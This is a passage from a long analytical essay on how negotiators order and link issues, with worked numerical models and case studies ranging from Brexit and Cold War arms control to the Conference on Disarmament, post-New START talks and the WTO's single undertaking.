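Sometimes both sides gain from the same order of issues. In Flamini's model, there is a pause between settling one issue and opening the next, and the later issue loses value during it. Suppose both sides agree that one issue is worth 30 and the other 10, and that the later issue loses a tenth of its value during the pause. Taking the big issue first gives them 30 + 9 = 39 to share, while taking the small one first gives them 10 + 27 = 37. Two equally patient parties would get 19.5 each instead of 18.5, so neither has a reason to object to taking the big issue first.

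The result holds only if the two sides have similar views of what matters. When their views differ, each wants its own priority first and the other's postponed, as A and B did. Flamini's companion paper, *Strategic Effects and Incentives in Multi-issue Bargaining Games*, finds that the two sides can sometimes still agree on an order in a model where neither can concede more than the whole of an issue.

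Both papers make an exception for a *difficult* issue, which Flamini defines as one where rejecting an offer might end the talks altogether. Both sides then want to negotiate it last, however important it is. Suppose talks on the difficult issue have a one-in-five chance of collapsing and preventing agreement on everything still unsettled. Settling the easy issue first protects it from that risk. The advantage is a fifth of the easy issue's value, regardless of how much the difficult issue is worth. But this works only if the easy agreement takes effect before any collapse. If nothing counts until everything is settled, the parties can still lose both.

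Flamini's model has only two players. Winter (1997), in *Negotiations in multi-issue committees*, studied how larger committees form an agenda, and also found a case for putting important issues first. The reason must differ from the one in Flamini's model, because Winter's committee members care almost exclusively about their top issue and lose nothing through delay. Winter made an exception too, and argued that Israelis and Palestinians would do better to leave Jerusalem until last because it was the most emotionally loaded issue. That advice assumes that both sides see Jerusalem as a danger to the talks. A side that sees it as the whole purpose of the talks may suspect that leaving it until last means never settling it.

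### Which partner to approach first

A government that needs several others to join a project also has to decide which to approach first. James Sebenius, a negotiation scholar, examined this choice in 1996, using examples ranging from land purchases to political endorsements. He advised negotiators to "get the easy parties on board first" when each party benefits from the others' taking part.

*Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) shows when this advice works and who loses from it. In its model, a lead negotiator makes separate deals with a strong partner and a weak one. A partner's strength is the probability that it, rather than the leader, makes the single take-it-or-leave-it offer in their negotiation. Suppose the project is an electricity grid. Joining is worth 4 to a partner that joins alone and 10 to each if both join. The leader's only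 income is the fees it charges them. The strong partner makes the offer with probability 0.8, and the weak one with probability 0.3.

If the leader starts with the strong partner, it has a 0.2 chance of making the offer, in which case it can charge the full 10 and expect another 7 from the weak partner. Otherwise the strong partner makes the offer and leaves the leader with only the 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 it could expect from a deal with the weak partner alone. On average the leader gets 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2.8 = 5.64. If it starts with the weak partner, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 8.64.

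The leader does better by starting with the weak partner. The first partner makes concessions in return for the other partner joining, which hasn't happened yet. The leader can get these concessions only when it makes the offer, which it does more often against a weak partner.

The advice reverses if the partners are rivals. Suppose joining is worth 10 to a partner that joins alone but only 4 to each if both join, as when two ports compete for the same traffic. The leader expects 6.96 if it starts with the strong partner and 3.96 if it starts with the weak one. The gap is 3 both here and in the earlier case, because it equals the difference in strength, 0.5, times the 6 that each partner gains or loses when the other joins.

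In the cases so far, partners could only accept or reject a deal, and the total gain was the same in either order. Münster and Reisinger find that when the parties can also choose the size of each deal, the total is at least as large if the leader negotiates with the strong partner first, whether the partners help or harm each other. The leader and its first partner consider the second deal only to the extent that the leader will profit from it, and the leader profits more from a second deal with a weak partner. A leader whose partners benefit each other may still choose the order that is worse for the group, because it gets a larger share of a smaller total. In extreme cases, this choice eliminates almost all of the total gain.

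Several of the model's assumptions suit companies better than states. The leader can collect payments, nobody renegotiates the first deal after seeing the second, and the first deal can't depend on what happens in the second. The main results also assume that a partner that stays out is unaffected when the other joins, although Münster and Reisinger find that the results still hold if such effects are small. In climate talks the effects are large, because a country that stays out still benefits from other countries' emissions cuts. One of Münster and Reisinger's own examples, a landlocked country bargaining with its neighbours over import quotas, fits the model much better than a treaty with 190 parties does.

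### How strong and weak groups see the same agenda

In these models, parties work out the consequences of an agenda and choose accordingly. Real people also read an agenda for signs of the other side's intentions. Kteily, Saguy and colleagues (2013), in *Negotiating Power*, tested how this depends on power. Participants received an invitation to negotiate from the other group in a conflict. Some invitations put the most consequential issues first, and others put them later. The researchers measured how willing participants were to negotiate.

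One of the experiments involved Palestinians living in the West Bank and Jewish Israelis, and both groups saw Israel as the more powerful side. According to *International Negotiations and Agenda Setting*, an article from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, the Palestinians were more willing to negotiate if the Israelis proposed taking the hardest issues first, while the Israelis were more willing if the Palestinians proposed starting with less contentious ones. Other experiments assigned people a high-power or low-power role and found the same pattern. Kteily's (2013) doctoral thesis, also called *Negotiating Power*, reports four experiments, and the published article reports five.

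Members of the weaker group suspected that an agenda of small issues was a way of stalling, while members of the stronger group felt threatened by one that opened with changes to the status quo. One side's preference for the status quo is enough to cause a sequencing dispute like this, even if both sides value the issues in the same way.

The Program on Negotiation advises weaker groups to offer to start with small issues, since this makes the stronger side more likely to take part. The experiments support that prediction, but they measured only willingness to begin talks. The weaker group fears that the stronger side will then take the gains from the small agreements and never discuss the large issues, in which case starting the talks will have achieved little. Setting a date to begin on the large issues would address this fear more directly, though it might also bring back the threat that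 kept the stronger side away.

### Brexit in 2017

In the talks on Britain's departure from the European Union, the EU imposed its order of issues. On 29 March 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, gave formal notice of withdrawal, which started a two-year negotiating period. In her letter she asked to agree the terms of the future partnership alongside those of the withdrawal. The other 27 governments refused this in the guidelines they adopted on 29 April. The first phase would deal with the rights of citizens, Britain's financial obligations and the Irish border. Talks on the future relationship, including trade, would begin only when the 27 decided there had been "sufficient progress" on the first phase.

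David Davis, the minister leading the British side, predicted in May that the timetable would be "the row of the summer". But the row ended on 19 June, the first day of formal talks, when Britain accepted the two phases. Theresa May had lost her majority in an election eleven days earlier.

The order suited the EU for much the same reason north-first suited A. Money and citizens' rights mattered a great deal to the 27, and Britain was anxious to get on to trade, so each month spent on the first phase hurt Britain more. In September May offered to keep paying into the EU's current budget, so that no member would have to pay more or receive less because Britain left. In October the 27 decided this was not enough. By December Britain had accepted a method of calculating its obligations that its own government estimated at £35 to 39 billion. On 15 December the 27 declared sufficient progress.

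It is harder to say how much of this Britain would have conceded anyway. Britain faced a deadline under any agenda, and the EU's economy was several times larger. The first-phase promises also did not take effect at once, because the guidelines stated that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. In the fishing example, that rule removes the advantage of going first, but only when the parties are patient, and a government facing a fixed exit date was not. Withdrawing the December promises would have reopened the first phase with less than sixteen months left. The fixed order also helped the EU because its members had similar interests in the money and in their citizens' rights, whereas trade talks might have divided them.

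The EU was the stronger side and wanted the hard issues first, unlike the stronger groups in the experiments by Kteily and colleagues. Those groups were protecting a status quo that favoured them, whereas the status quo in 2017 was due to expire in March 2019 whatever happened, and small agreements would not have preserved it.

The Irish border did not fit into the first phase. All sides wanted to avoid customs posts between Northern Ireland and the Republic. Whether the border needed any depended on how closely Britain would follow EU customs and product rules, which was a question about the future relationship. British ministers argued, correctly, that they could not settle the border before they knew the terms of trade. The EU would not discuss the terms of trade until there was progress on the border. If the dots in the diagram stand for issues, this was a circular wait between two of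 them.

The negotiators broke the deadlock on 8 December with a joint report that listed three solutions in order of preference. The future relationship might remove the need for border checks. If not, Britain would propose specific arrangements for Ireland. If the two sides could agree on neither, Britain would maintain "full alignment" with the EU rules that supported cooperation across the border. The report also promised no new regulatory barriers between Northern Ireland and the rest of the United Kingdom, as the Northern Irish unionists on whose votes May depended had insisted. Nobody had to decide yet which solution would apply, so the trade talks could begin.

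The third solution became known as the backstop, and the difficulty returned when lawyers drafted it. In February 2018 the EU published a draft that would have kept Northern Ireland, but not Great Britain, in its customs territory, and May said that no British prime minister could agree to it. A later version covered the whole United Kingdom. Many members of her party feared that it would trap Britain in a customs union, and the House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times between January and March 2019. In October 2019 her successor, Boris Johnson, accepted checks on goods crossing the Irish Sea, before talks on a trade agreement had begun.

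## Linkage in arms control talks

In the Brexit negotiations, the EU made trade talks wait for progress on the financial settlement and the Irish border. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union linked agreement on one type of missile to agreement on others, to missile defences and to distant wars. Both governments' internal records are now largely open, so researchers can see what each side hoped to gain from a link and what it got.

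### When a link helps and when it hurts

Suppose a limit on missile defences would benefit the Soviet Union by 4 units and harm the United States by 2, while a limit on offensive missiles would benefit the United States by 3 and harm the Soviet Union by 1. Each government would veto the limit that harms it. If they link the two limits, the United States gains 1 and the Soviet Union gains 3, so both can sign. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) explained such links through the economics of exchange. Governments can rarely pay each other in cash for a concession, but they can offer a concession on another issue in return. Linkage makes this arms control bargain possible, whereas in the fishing example it improved a bargain that the two states could have struck anyway.

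Tollison and Willett thought that most of the famous cases had a different motive, with a government using its strength on one subject to get its way on another. Suppose arms talks are worth 6 to Moscow and only 1 to Washington. Washington refuses to hold them unless Moscow helps it in Vietnam, which would leave Moscow 4 worse off and Washington 3 better off. Moscow might accept because it would still gain 2 overall, although it would have gained 6 without the link. The threat works because Washington loses only 1 by refusing to talk. If the talks were also worth 6 to Washington, Moscow could wait.

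Adding an issue can also ruin a deal. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined how adding issues can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to what it would get without one, and how it can shrink or destroy that zone. Suppose a treaty on medium-range missiles is worth 2 to each side, but Moscow will sign it only together with limits on an American defence programme, which are worth 3 to Moscow and mean a loss of 8 for Washington. The package would leave Washington 6 worse off and Moscow only 5 better off, so Moscow could not fully compensate Washington even if it could pay in cash.

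| Linked issues | First alone (US, USSR) | Second alone (US, USSR) | Together (US, USSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive limits and defensive limits | 3, −1 | −2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Arms talks and help in Vietnam | 1, 6 | 3, −4 | 4, 2 |
| Medium-range treaty and limits on US defences | 2, 2 | −8, 3 | −6, 5 |

These sums leave out the work of negotiating. Sebenius warned that adding issues makes talks more complex, requires more information and causes trouble inside each government. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that both of the early papers stressed such difficulties. Adding parties complicates negotiations further, because some of them can make separate deals. Conconi and Perroni (2000), in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*, modelled countries that can choose different partners for different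 issues. In their model, requiring countries to settle the issues together helped cooperation in some cases and in others broke up an agreement that would otherwise have held.

### Nixon's attempt of 1969

The Johnson administration had agreed with Moscow to begin talks on strategic weapons (long-range missiles and bombers), but shelved the talks after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting Soviet help in ending the Vietnam war and calming the Middle East, and he thought Moscow wanted the talks badly enough to give that help in return. "Talking on the strategic arms issues is certainly the carrot," he told the National Security Council on 25 January, according to *Soviet Union, January 1969–October 1970*, a State Department volume of declassified records.

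On 2 January, Henry Kissinger, who was about to become national security adviser, told a Soviet embassy officer that the new administration wanted more progress on Vietnam and the Middle East before it committed itself to arms talks. Nixon explained this condition in a letter to his secretary of state, William Rogers, on 4 February. Nixon's predecessor had tried to insulate arms control from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this let the Soviet Union use talks as a safety valve while it made trouble, and he wanted to "keep open the option that there may be no talks at all".

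Soviet officials were wary of linkage from the start. At a lunch in late January, the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuri Tcherniakov, said his government was ready to discuss missiles, Vietnam, Europe and the Middle East. When asked whether he meant simultaneously, he asked whether the word implied making the substance of one subject a condition for talks on another. He warned that Moscow was very sensitive to any hint of "blackmail". Llewellyn Thompson, a veteran American ambassador to Moscow, advised Nixon against tying the start of talks to political concessions because he feared it would have the opposite effect.

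Nixon soon retreated. On 17 February he told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the talks did not have to wait for larger political settlements, and asked only that they work on both in parallel. Dobrynin agreed that progress in one area was bound to affect others, but suggested not beginning with the hardest issues.

Over the next eight months, Washington went from keeping Moscow waiting to waiting for Moscow's reply. The volume's next chapter, *Establishment of the Kissinger–Dobrynin Channel*, records that in May Dobrynin complained to Thompson about American press reports that economic trouble had made Moscow eager to talk. His superiors had told him more than a month earlier to stop raising the subject. A government that looks desperate for a deal gets a worse one, as in Fearon's model of waiting. At the same meeting Thompson, on instructions, said that Rogers hoped to discuss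 a date and place within days. Kissinger pointed out to Nixon that the president had not yet decided how to proceed. By June Washington was proposing places for the talks, and in September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked Rogers not to press him for a reply.

Dobrynin replied on 20 October, proposing that the talks open on 17 November. Nixon agreed, then lectured him for half an hour. He said the United States had stopped bombing North Vietnam almost a year earlier, and the Soviet Union had done nothing in return except help settle the shape of the negotiating table. If Moscow helped end the war, he would do "something more dramatic than they could now imagine" for US-Soviet relations. The talks opened on 17 November, as Moscow had proposed.

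Linking the arms talks to other issues gained Washington very little on Vietnam in 1969. Moscow did hold regular discussions with Washington about the Middle East that year, but it had been asking for those since before Nixon's inauguration. The failure is consistent with each side's interest in the arms talks, which turned out not to matter so much more to Moscow than to Washington. Moscow may also have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon assumed, in which case it could not have delivered what he wanted, whatever Washington offered.

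Defenders of linkage can point to 1972. In March, North Vietnam launched an offensive with largely Soviet supplies, which severely jeopardised the linkage strategy, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*. Nixon resumed bombing and mined North Vietnam's harbours three weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*. The Soviet leaders received him anyway. They evidently valued the summit, and Nixon's visit to Beijing that February had given them another reason to want it. This is some evidence that a stake in good relations restrains a government, although it restrained Moscow's response to the bombing without preventing the offensive.

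### The link inside the treaty

A narrower link worked much better. In December 1970 Moscow proposed an agreement on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems first, leaving offensive weapons for later. The Soviet Union was building long-range missiles quickly, while the United States had a more ambitious defence programme, SAFEGUARD. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, explain that Nixon and Kissinger saw SAFEGUARD as their leverage over the Soviet build-up and did not want to give it up before the build-up was under negotiation. Some American officials preferred Moscow's order, arguing that once both sides had strictly limited their defences, neither would need more missiles to overcome them.

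On 9 January 1971 Kissinger privately offered Dobrynin a compromise that coupled an ABM agreement with a freeze on new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles while the two sides worked on a fuller agreement on offensive weapons. Moscow accepted the principle in February and the basic terms in late April. Nixon announced the breakthrough on 20 May. A year later the two governments signed a permanent treaty on defences and a five-year freeze on some offensive weapons, known jointly as SALT I.

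In this case, shown in the first row of the table, the subjects were militarily connected because the number of missiles a country thinks it needs depends on the defences those missiles have to get through. Each side also had a programme under way that the other wanted to stop, so neither had to offer to use its influence over a third country in exchange.

The link caused problems inside the American government. To keep control of it, Nixon and Kissinger hid the private channel from the secretary of state and their own chief negotiator, and they grew angry when Soviet delegates in Vienna formally proposed something Kissinger had already turned down in private. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), based on about 1,000 pages of the records, harshly criticizes the result, describing a president unsure of the issues and an adviser who controlled what he heard.

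### Reykjavik and the package that came apart

In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend against ballistic missiles partly from space. Mikhail Gorbachev met him at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986 and offered to halve strategic arsenals and remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would have to stay in the ABM treaty for ten years and keep tests of space-based defences inside the laboratory.

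Reagan and Gorbachev came very close to agreement on the weapons themselves. For longer-range intermediate nuclear forces (INF), they settled on 100 warheads each worldwide and none in Europe. But Gorbachev had made the whole package conditional on confining missile defense testing to the laboratory, and Reagan refused, so they left without an agreement.

Gorbachev had a serious reason to tie strategic cuts to SDI. Deep cuts would make American defences more valuable, because a defence that could never stop ten thousand warheads might stop a good part of a much smaller force. That reasoning hardly applied to medium-range missiles, which were aimed mainly at Europe and Asia. He had added them to the package so that refusing it would mean giving up more.

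On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev took medium-range missiles out of the package again and offered a separate treaty on them. The Politburo had discussed Soviet policy two days earlier, according to a record translated by the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington. Gorbachev changed course partly because Reagan had shown no sign of trading SDI for anything. He was also influenced by Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, who argued that the package now limited Moscow's own options, and by the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, who told a Moscow forum that cheap countermeasures could defeat SDI. Gorbachev also wanted the missile treaty for its own sake. He later told The Moscow Times (2012) that the leadership had come to see the deployment of Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe as a mistake. NATO had responded to it by placing American Pershing II missiles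 in West Germany, only minutes' flight from Soviet territory.

He kept the wider agenda. On the evening of the announcement, the Soviet negotiator Yuli Vorontsov told his American counterpart Paul Nitze that Moscow meant to keep negotiating on strategic and space weapons at the same time, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*. The only change was that the parallel talks no longer had to finish together.

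Four days later, the United States proposed a draft treaty based on the Reykjavik formula. Moscow then agreed to eliminate the last 100 warheads too. It also gave up the new SS-23, or Oka, which Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* counts among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. By the June 1991 deadline, the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and the Soviet Union had destroyed over twice as many as the United States, according to *Continuing Arms Reduction after the INF Treaty*, a teaching resource from RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University.

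Moscow obtained no agreed limit on SDI from the months of linkage. Congress did restrict SDI tests at the end of 1987, but it had its own reasons, including cost and a dispute with Reagan over what the ABM treaty allowed. One argument for the linkage is that the package produced the formula on which the treaty was built. However, Reagan had been proposing to eliminate these missiles worldwide since November 1981, as he pointed out in a statement of 3 March 1987 (Reagan Library, 1987), so he needed no inducement to accept deep cuts.

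Reagan credited a different kind of leverage. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy new missiles while offering to negotiate about them, and he believed the allies' firmness in carrying out that decision brought the Soviet Union back to negotiations. This explanation is more persuasive, since the Pershing missiles were a concrete threat that Moscow could seek to remove by making concessions. However, it supports keeping leverage within a subject and provides little support for linking one subject to another.

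The separation also had a drawback for anyone who wanted more than one treaty. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that Soviet proposals in 1987 included far deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections than the two sides adopted. Strategic weapons stayed tied to SDI until Moscow dropped that condition too, in September 1989. The two governments signed the first treaty reducing those weapons in July 1991.

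### Sixty-five vetoes in Geneva

Gorbachev could separate the issues in his package on his own, but the Conference on Disarmament needs every member's consent to do the same, because it decides procedure as well as substance by consensus. Its presidency changes every four working weeks, and it needs a new programme of work each year.

Four subjects compete for time at the Conference on Disarmament. Western governments have mostly wanted a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. China and Russia have pressed for a treaty on weapons in space. Many non-aligned states put nuclear disarmament first, and they also want binding security assurances, which are promises by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. If a group lets another group's subject go ahead alone, it gives up leverage it could use to get its own subject negotiated.

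In 2009 the members briefly found a way around this. On 29 May, under an Algerian president, they adopted a programme that set up working groups on all four subjects at the same time. Only the group on fissile material had a mandate to negotiate, while the other three were to hold discussions. The members had stopped insisting that the subjects be treated equally.

After the Conference on Disarmament adopted a programme of work in May 2009, its members still needed consensus on a timetable and on chairs for the groups. Pakistan, which had let the programme pass, now objected to how the Conference would divide the time and rotate the chairs. The session ended in September without any negotiating meetings, and the programme lapsed with it. In 2010 Pakistan opposed any new mandate to negotiate on fissile material. It feared that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger potential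 stockpile, particularly after nuclear exporters agreed in 2008 to sell India uranium for its power stations, which freed India's own uranium for weapons. Pakistan had used the timetable dispute to block a treaty it did not want in that form.

Linkage is much harder to manage among 65 members who must all agree than between two governments. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, all 65 would accept it about 52 per cent of the time. If linking one more subject lowered each member's chance to 98 per cent, that figure would fall to about 27 per cent. Real members don't decide independently, since many vote with allies, but a package still has to avoid giving any member a reason to refuse.

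States can instead move the talks to another forum. When India blocked the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which could approve it by majority. The treaty has still not entered into force because of its own ratification rules. In 2017 a large majority of UN members adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no state that has them took part.

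In recent years the Conference on Disarmament has set up subsidiary bodies to discuss its subjects, but it has not started the negotiations it approved in 2009. In February 2026 it served mainly as a platform for speeches. The day after the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, used it to call for a broader agreement and accuse China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. China rejected the charge.

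### Leverage, fairness and ratification

SALT I is the strongest example of linkage working as leverage. If Washington had agreed to limit missile defences first, it would have had little left to bargain with to slow the Soviet build-up. Linkage failed in 1969 and at Reykjavik, where the government making the link misjudged how much the other side would give up in return for what it offered.

The fairness argument for linkage is stronger when weak states make it than when strong ones do. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have said that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, and they hold large stocks, so a ban on production alone would constrain them little. States without nuclear weapons gave up the option of building them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, partly in exchange for a promise of disarmament. Withholding agreement on other subjects is one of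 the few ways they can press for that disarmament. But a state that wants no treaty at all can make the same argument, and other states then lose the benefits of the agreement it blocks.

Sometimes a legislature makes the link whether or not the negotiators want it. Nixon told Dobrynin in February 1969 that trouble in Berlin would make it harder to get the Non-Proliferation Treaty through the Senate. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the SALT II treaty, which was never ratified. In 2010 the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons facilities while it was seeking votes for New START, and the Senate approved that treaty by 71 to 26. A president who expects such demands can sensibly include them from the start. But a narrow treaty can also be easier to ratify. The INF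 treaty dealt with one class of weapons and did not cover the Strategic Defense Initiative, and it passed the Senate easily despite critics who thought it exposed Europe.

### Who goes first after New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months, with little agreement on what should follow.

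President Vladimir Putin offered in September 2025 to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump chose to seek a new and better treaty instead. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in February that real arms control was impossible without China because its arsenal was large and growing fast. But China's government, in a policy paper of November 2025, called on the states with the largest arsenals to make drastic cuts first so that others could join later. Its foreign ministry has described the demand that China join now as neither reasonable nor realistic. Russia says that if the talks widen beyond two countries, Britain and France must join too.

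Washington will not accept new limits until China does, and China is waiting for deep cuts by Washington and Moscow. This is a circular wait, and both sides have real concerns. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads in their military stockpiles, and China has about 600. China would have to accept limits while far behind and let inspectors see an arsenal that it protects partly through secrecy. The United States fears that if it and Russia cut first, China will use the time to catch up. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

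China's condition also lacks a clear end point. Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, came closest to giving a figure in July 2020, when he said that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to its level. On present estimates, that would mean an American cut of about 85 per cent.

Trump kept seeking three-way talks with Russia and China, and the White House called for them on 25 September 2026, after a state visit by President Xi Jinping (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). The three leaders met at a summit in Shenzhen in November. Before the summit, Averre (2026) observed in a Newsweek analysis, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, that they had yet to decide what to discuss. The White House spoke of reducing the number of weapons, DiNanno spoke of limiting the build-up,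 and Trump had just suggested that everyone give up nuclear weapons altogether.

They agreed on much less. According to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, they accepted the need to reduce nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) indicates that talks on risk reduction will follow. Such talks usually cover measures like hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, which need no agreement on numbers. The United States can say that it has brought China into talks, while China can say that it has accepted no limit on its weapons.

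## The single undertaking in trade rounds

Washington and Moscow chose case by case which subjects to link, but the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most of the world's trade, tied theirs together in advance. Their negotiating rounds last for years and cover subjects from farm subsidies to customs paperwork. When they launched the latest round at Doha in November 2001, they promised to treat it as a single undertaking.

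### Everything at once

Paragraph 47 of the Doha Declaration applies the single undertaking to the "conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of whatever the talks produce. In *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, Robert Wolfe (2008) explains that "conduct" means negotiators work on every subject at the same time, in separate groups. "Conclusion" means no agreement on one subject is final until all members agree on every subject. "Entry into force" means the new rules take effect for all members at the same time. The rule is meant to prevent disputes over the order of discussion, agreement or performance by having members do each of these on all subjects at once.

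As an exception, the same paragraph lets members put an early agreement into effect before they finish the rest of the round, as long as they count it when they judge the overall balance. The exception mattered little until 2013.

The WTO decides by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member present objects. The single undertaking requires agreement on every subject in a round, which seems to make failure likely. Suppose a round covers 20 subjects and each has a 95 per cent chance of agreement, independently of the others. If members could sign the subjects separately, they would agree on 19 of them on average. But the chance of agreement on all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and with 30 subjects it falls to about 21 per cent.

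That calculation treats each subject as a separate vote, which is a mistake when members can offset a loss on one subject with gains on others. Suppose each of the 20 subjects gives a member a 95 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 5 per cent chance of losing 4. A member that judges each subject alone has a 64 per cent chance of vetoing at least one. If it judges the whole package, it is worse off only if it loses on five or more subjects, which has a probability of about 0.3 per cent. With 150 such members whose results are independent, there is a 68 per cent chance that the package leaves none of them worse off, but at least one veto is almost certain if they judge the subjects separately.

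This is the usual argument for a package deal, applied to a very large group. But a member that would gain from the package may still hold out for a larger share, and the more subjects the rule ties together, the more that member can delay by doing so.

### From 1986 to Doha

Governments had tried a weaker version in the Tokyo Round of the 1970s. They declared that the elements of the negotiations would "move forward together", but at the end they let each country choose which codes to sign on subjects such as subsidies. Many developing countries did not join the codes.

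Wolfe records conflicting accounts of why negotiators adopted a stronger rule in the Uruguay Round, launched at Punta del Este in 1986. Some say its purpose was to get around a group led by Brazil and India, which wanted to keep services out of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. Others say that American negotiators turned to it only in 1990, when they began to worry that countries would again pick and choose which agreements to sign. A third account dates it to 1991, when negotiators were planning one system for settling disputes over goods, services and intellectual property, and wanted the agreements to form one structure too. Each account may be right about a different moment. The 1986 declaration treated the launch and conduct of the talks, and the implementation of their results, as parts of a single undertaking. The word "conclusion"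 appeared only in 2001.

By 1994 the single undertaking had become a condition of membership in the new WTO. A country had to accept 17 trade agreements together, without reservations. The United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Developing countries accepted rules on intellectual property and investment that many of them did not want. In return, industrial countries accepted new limits on their policies in areas such as textiles and tropical products. Many developing countries later considered this a poor bargain, and their complaints slowed the launch of the next round.

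In the Doha Round the rule also began to work in their favour. When members have to settle everything together and by consensus, large members can't easily ignore a small one, and Wolfe thinks the rule lets small members get the most out of their veto. Rich countries that wanted freer trade in services had to offer something on agriculture. The European Union (EU) also used the rule, insisting that talks on different subjects keep to matching timetables so that it could weigh its farm concessions against its gains elsewhere.

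But simultaneous talks didn't end the argument over order. Some members thought progress on services depended on progress on agriculture, while others thought the reverse, and each side was still waiting for the other.

### Would a looser rule have helped?

By 2008 several economists and trade lawyers wanted WTO members to relax or drop the single undertaking. Wolfe tried to work out what would have happened without it by asking ten questions about how the WTO might otherwise reach decisions.

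Wolfe began by asking which subject would have gone first if members had negotiated one at a time. Agriculture faced the largest obstacles, and services mattered most to some of the rich countries. The Uruguay Round agreements required new talks on both from 2000, and members tried to negotiate the two separately, but those talks made no progress. Supporters of separate deals pointed to the agreements of the 1990s on telecommunications, financial services and information technology. Wolfe thought those examples were misleading because they were mostly unfinished business from the Uruguay Round and didn't disturb the balance members had already struck.

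Voting looked no better to him, because each element of a farm deal would attract a different majority, and a major trading power that lost a vote might leave the talks. He gave more weight to the idea of a *critical mass*, in which the members that account for most of the trade in a sector make a deal among themselves. Groups like this already did much of the negotiating inside the round. But each country had a different set of important trading partners, so no pair could close its bargain until the others had closed theirs.

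Wolfe borrows the term "circular logrolling" for this pattern, in which each member makes a concession to one country and receives its benefit from another. The river example had the same pattern with three parties, while a trade round has some 150 members. No member has to go first if they all sign at the same time.

He acknowledged that parallel talks exhaust small delegations and that developing countries, because they can't opt out of an agreement, demand many more exemptions from it. He couldn't say whether the rule made rounds longer, since later rounds also had more members and harder subjects. On balance, he concluded that the rule helped and that the WTO could not succeed without it.

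The weakest part of Wolfe's case is the evidence from the separate talks that began in 2000. Ministers had tried to launch a new round in Seattle just weeks earlier and still hoped to launch one. Governments that expected a larger package had good reason to save their concessions for it, so we can't infer from the talks' failure how separate talks would go if members knew that no package was coming. Wolfe also found no other international organisation with a similar rule to compare with the WTO.

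### Eighteen topics out of twenty

Wolfe presented his paper in June 2008. In late July, ministers from about 30 members met in Geneva to settle the Doha Round's "modalities", the formulas for cutting tariffs and subsidies. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, had a list of 20 topics. By his account, positions had converged on 18 when the meeting collapsed over the nineteenth, a special safeguard that would let developing countries raise tariffs when farm imports surged. A compromise text would have allowed tariffs above the old ceilings only after imports had risen by 40 per cent. India wanted a much lower threshold, and the United States refused.

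It is far from certain that the round was one topic away from success, although the result seems to fit the 36 per cent calculation. Ministers never reached the twentieth topic, cotton, which was also difficult for the United States, and they had not finished the texts on services and other subjects outside the list. India's commerce minister, Kamal Nath, said that he could negotiate commerce but not the livelihoods of poor farmers, and a package can't compensate a government for a loss that it refuses to weigh against gains elsewhere.

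Wolfe (2010), in *Endogenous Learning and Consensual Understanding in Multilateral Negotiations*, argued instead that such impasses arise because negotiators can't bargain over what they don't understand, and that members must agree on the nature of a problem before they can trade concessions on it. If so, the difficulty of the subjects would be more to blame than the rule. But the rule would still have made members who understood one another on one subject wait for progress on the rest.

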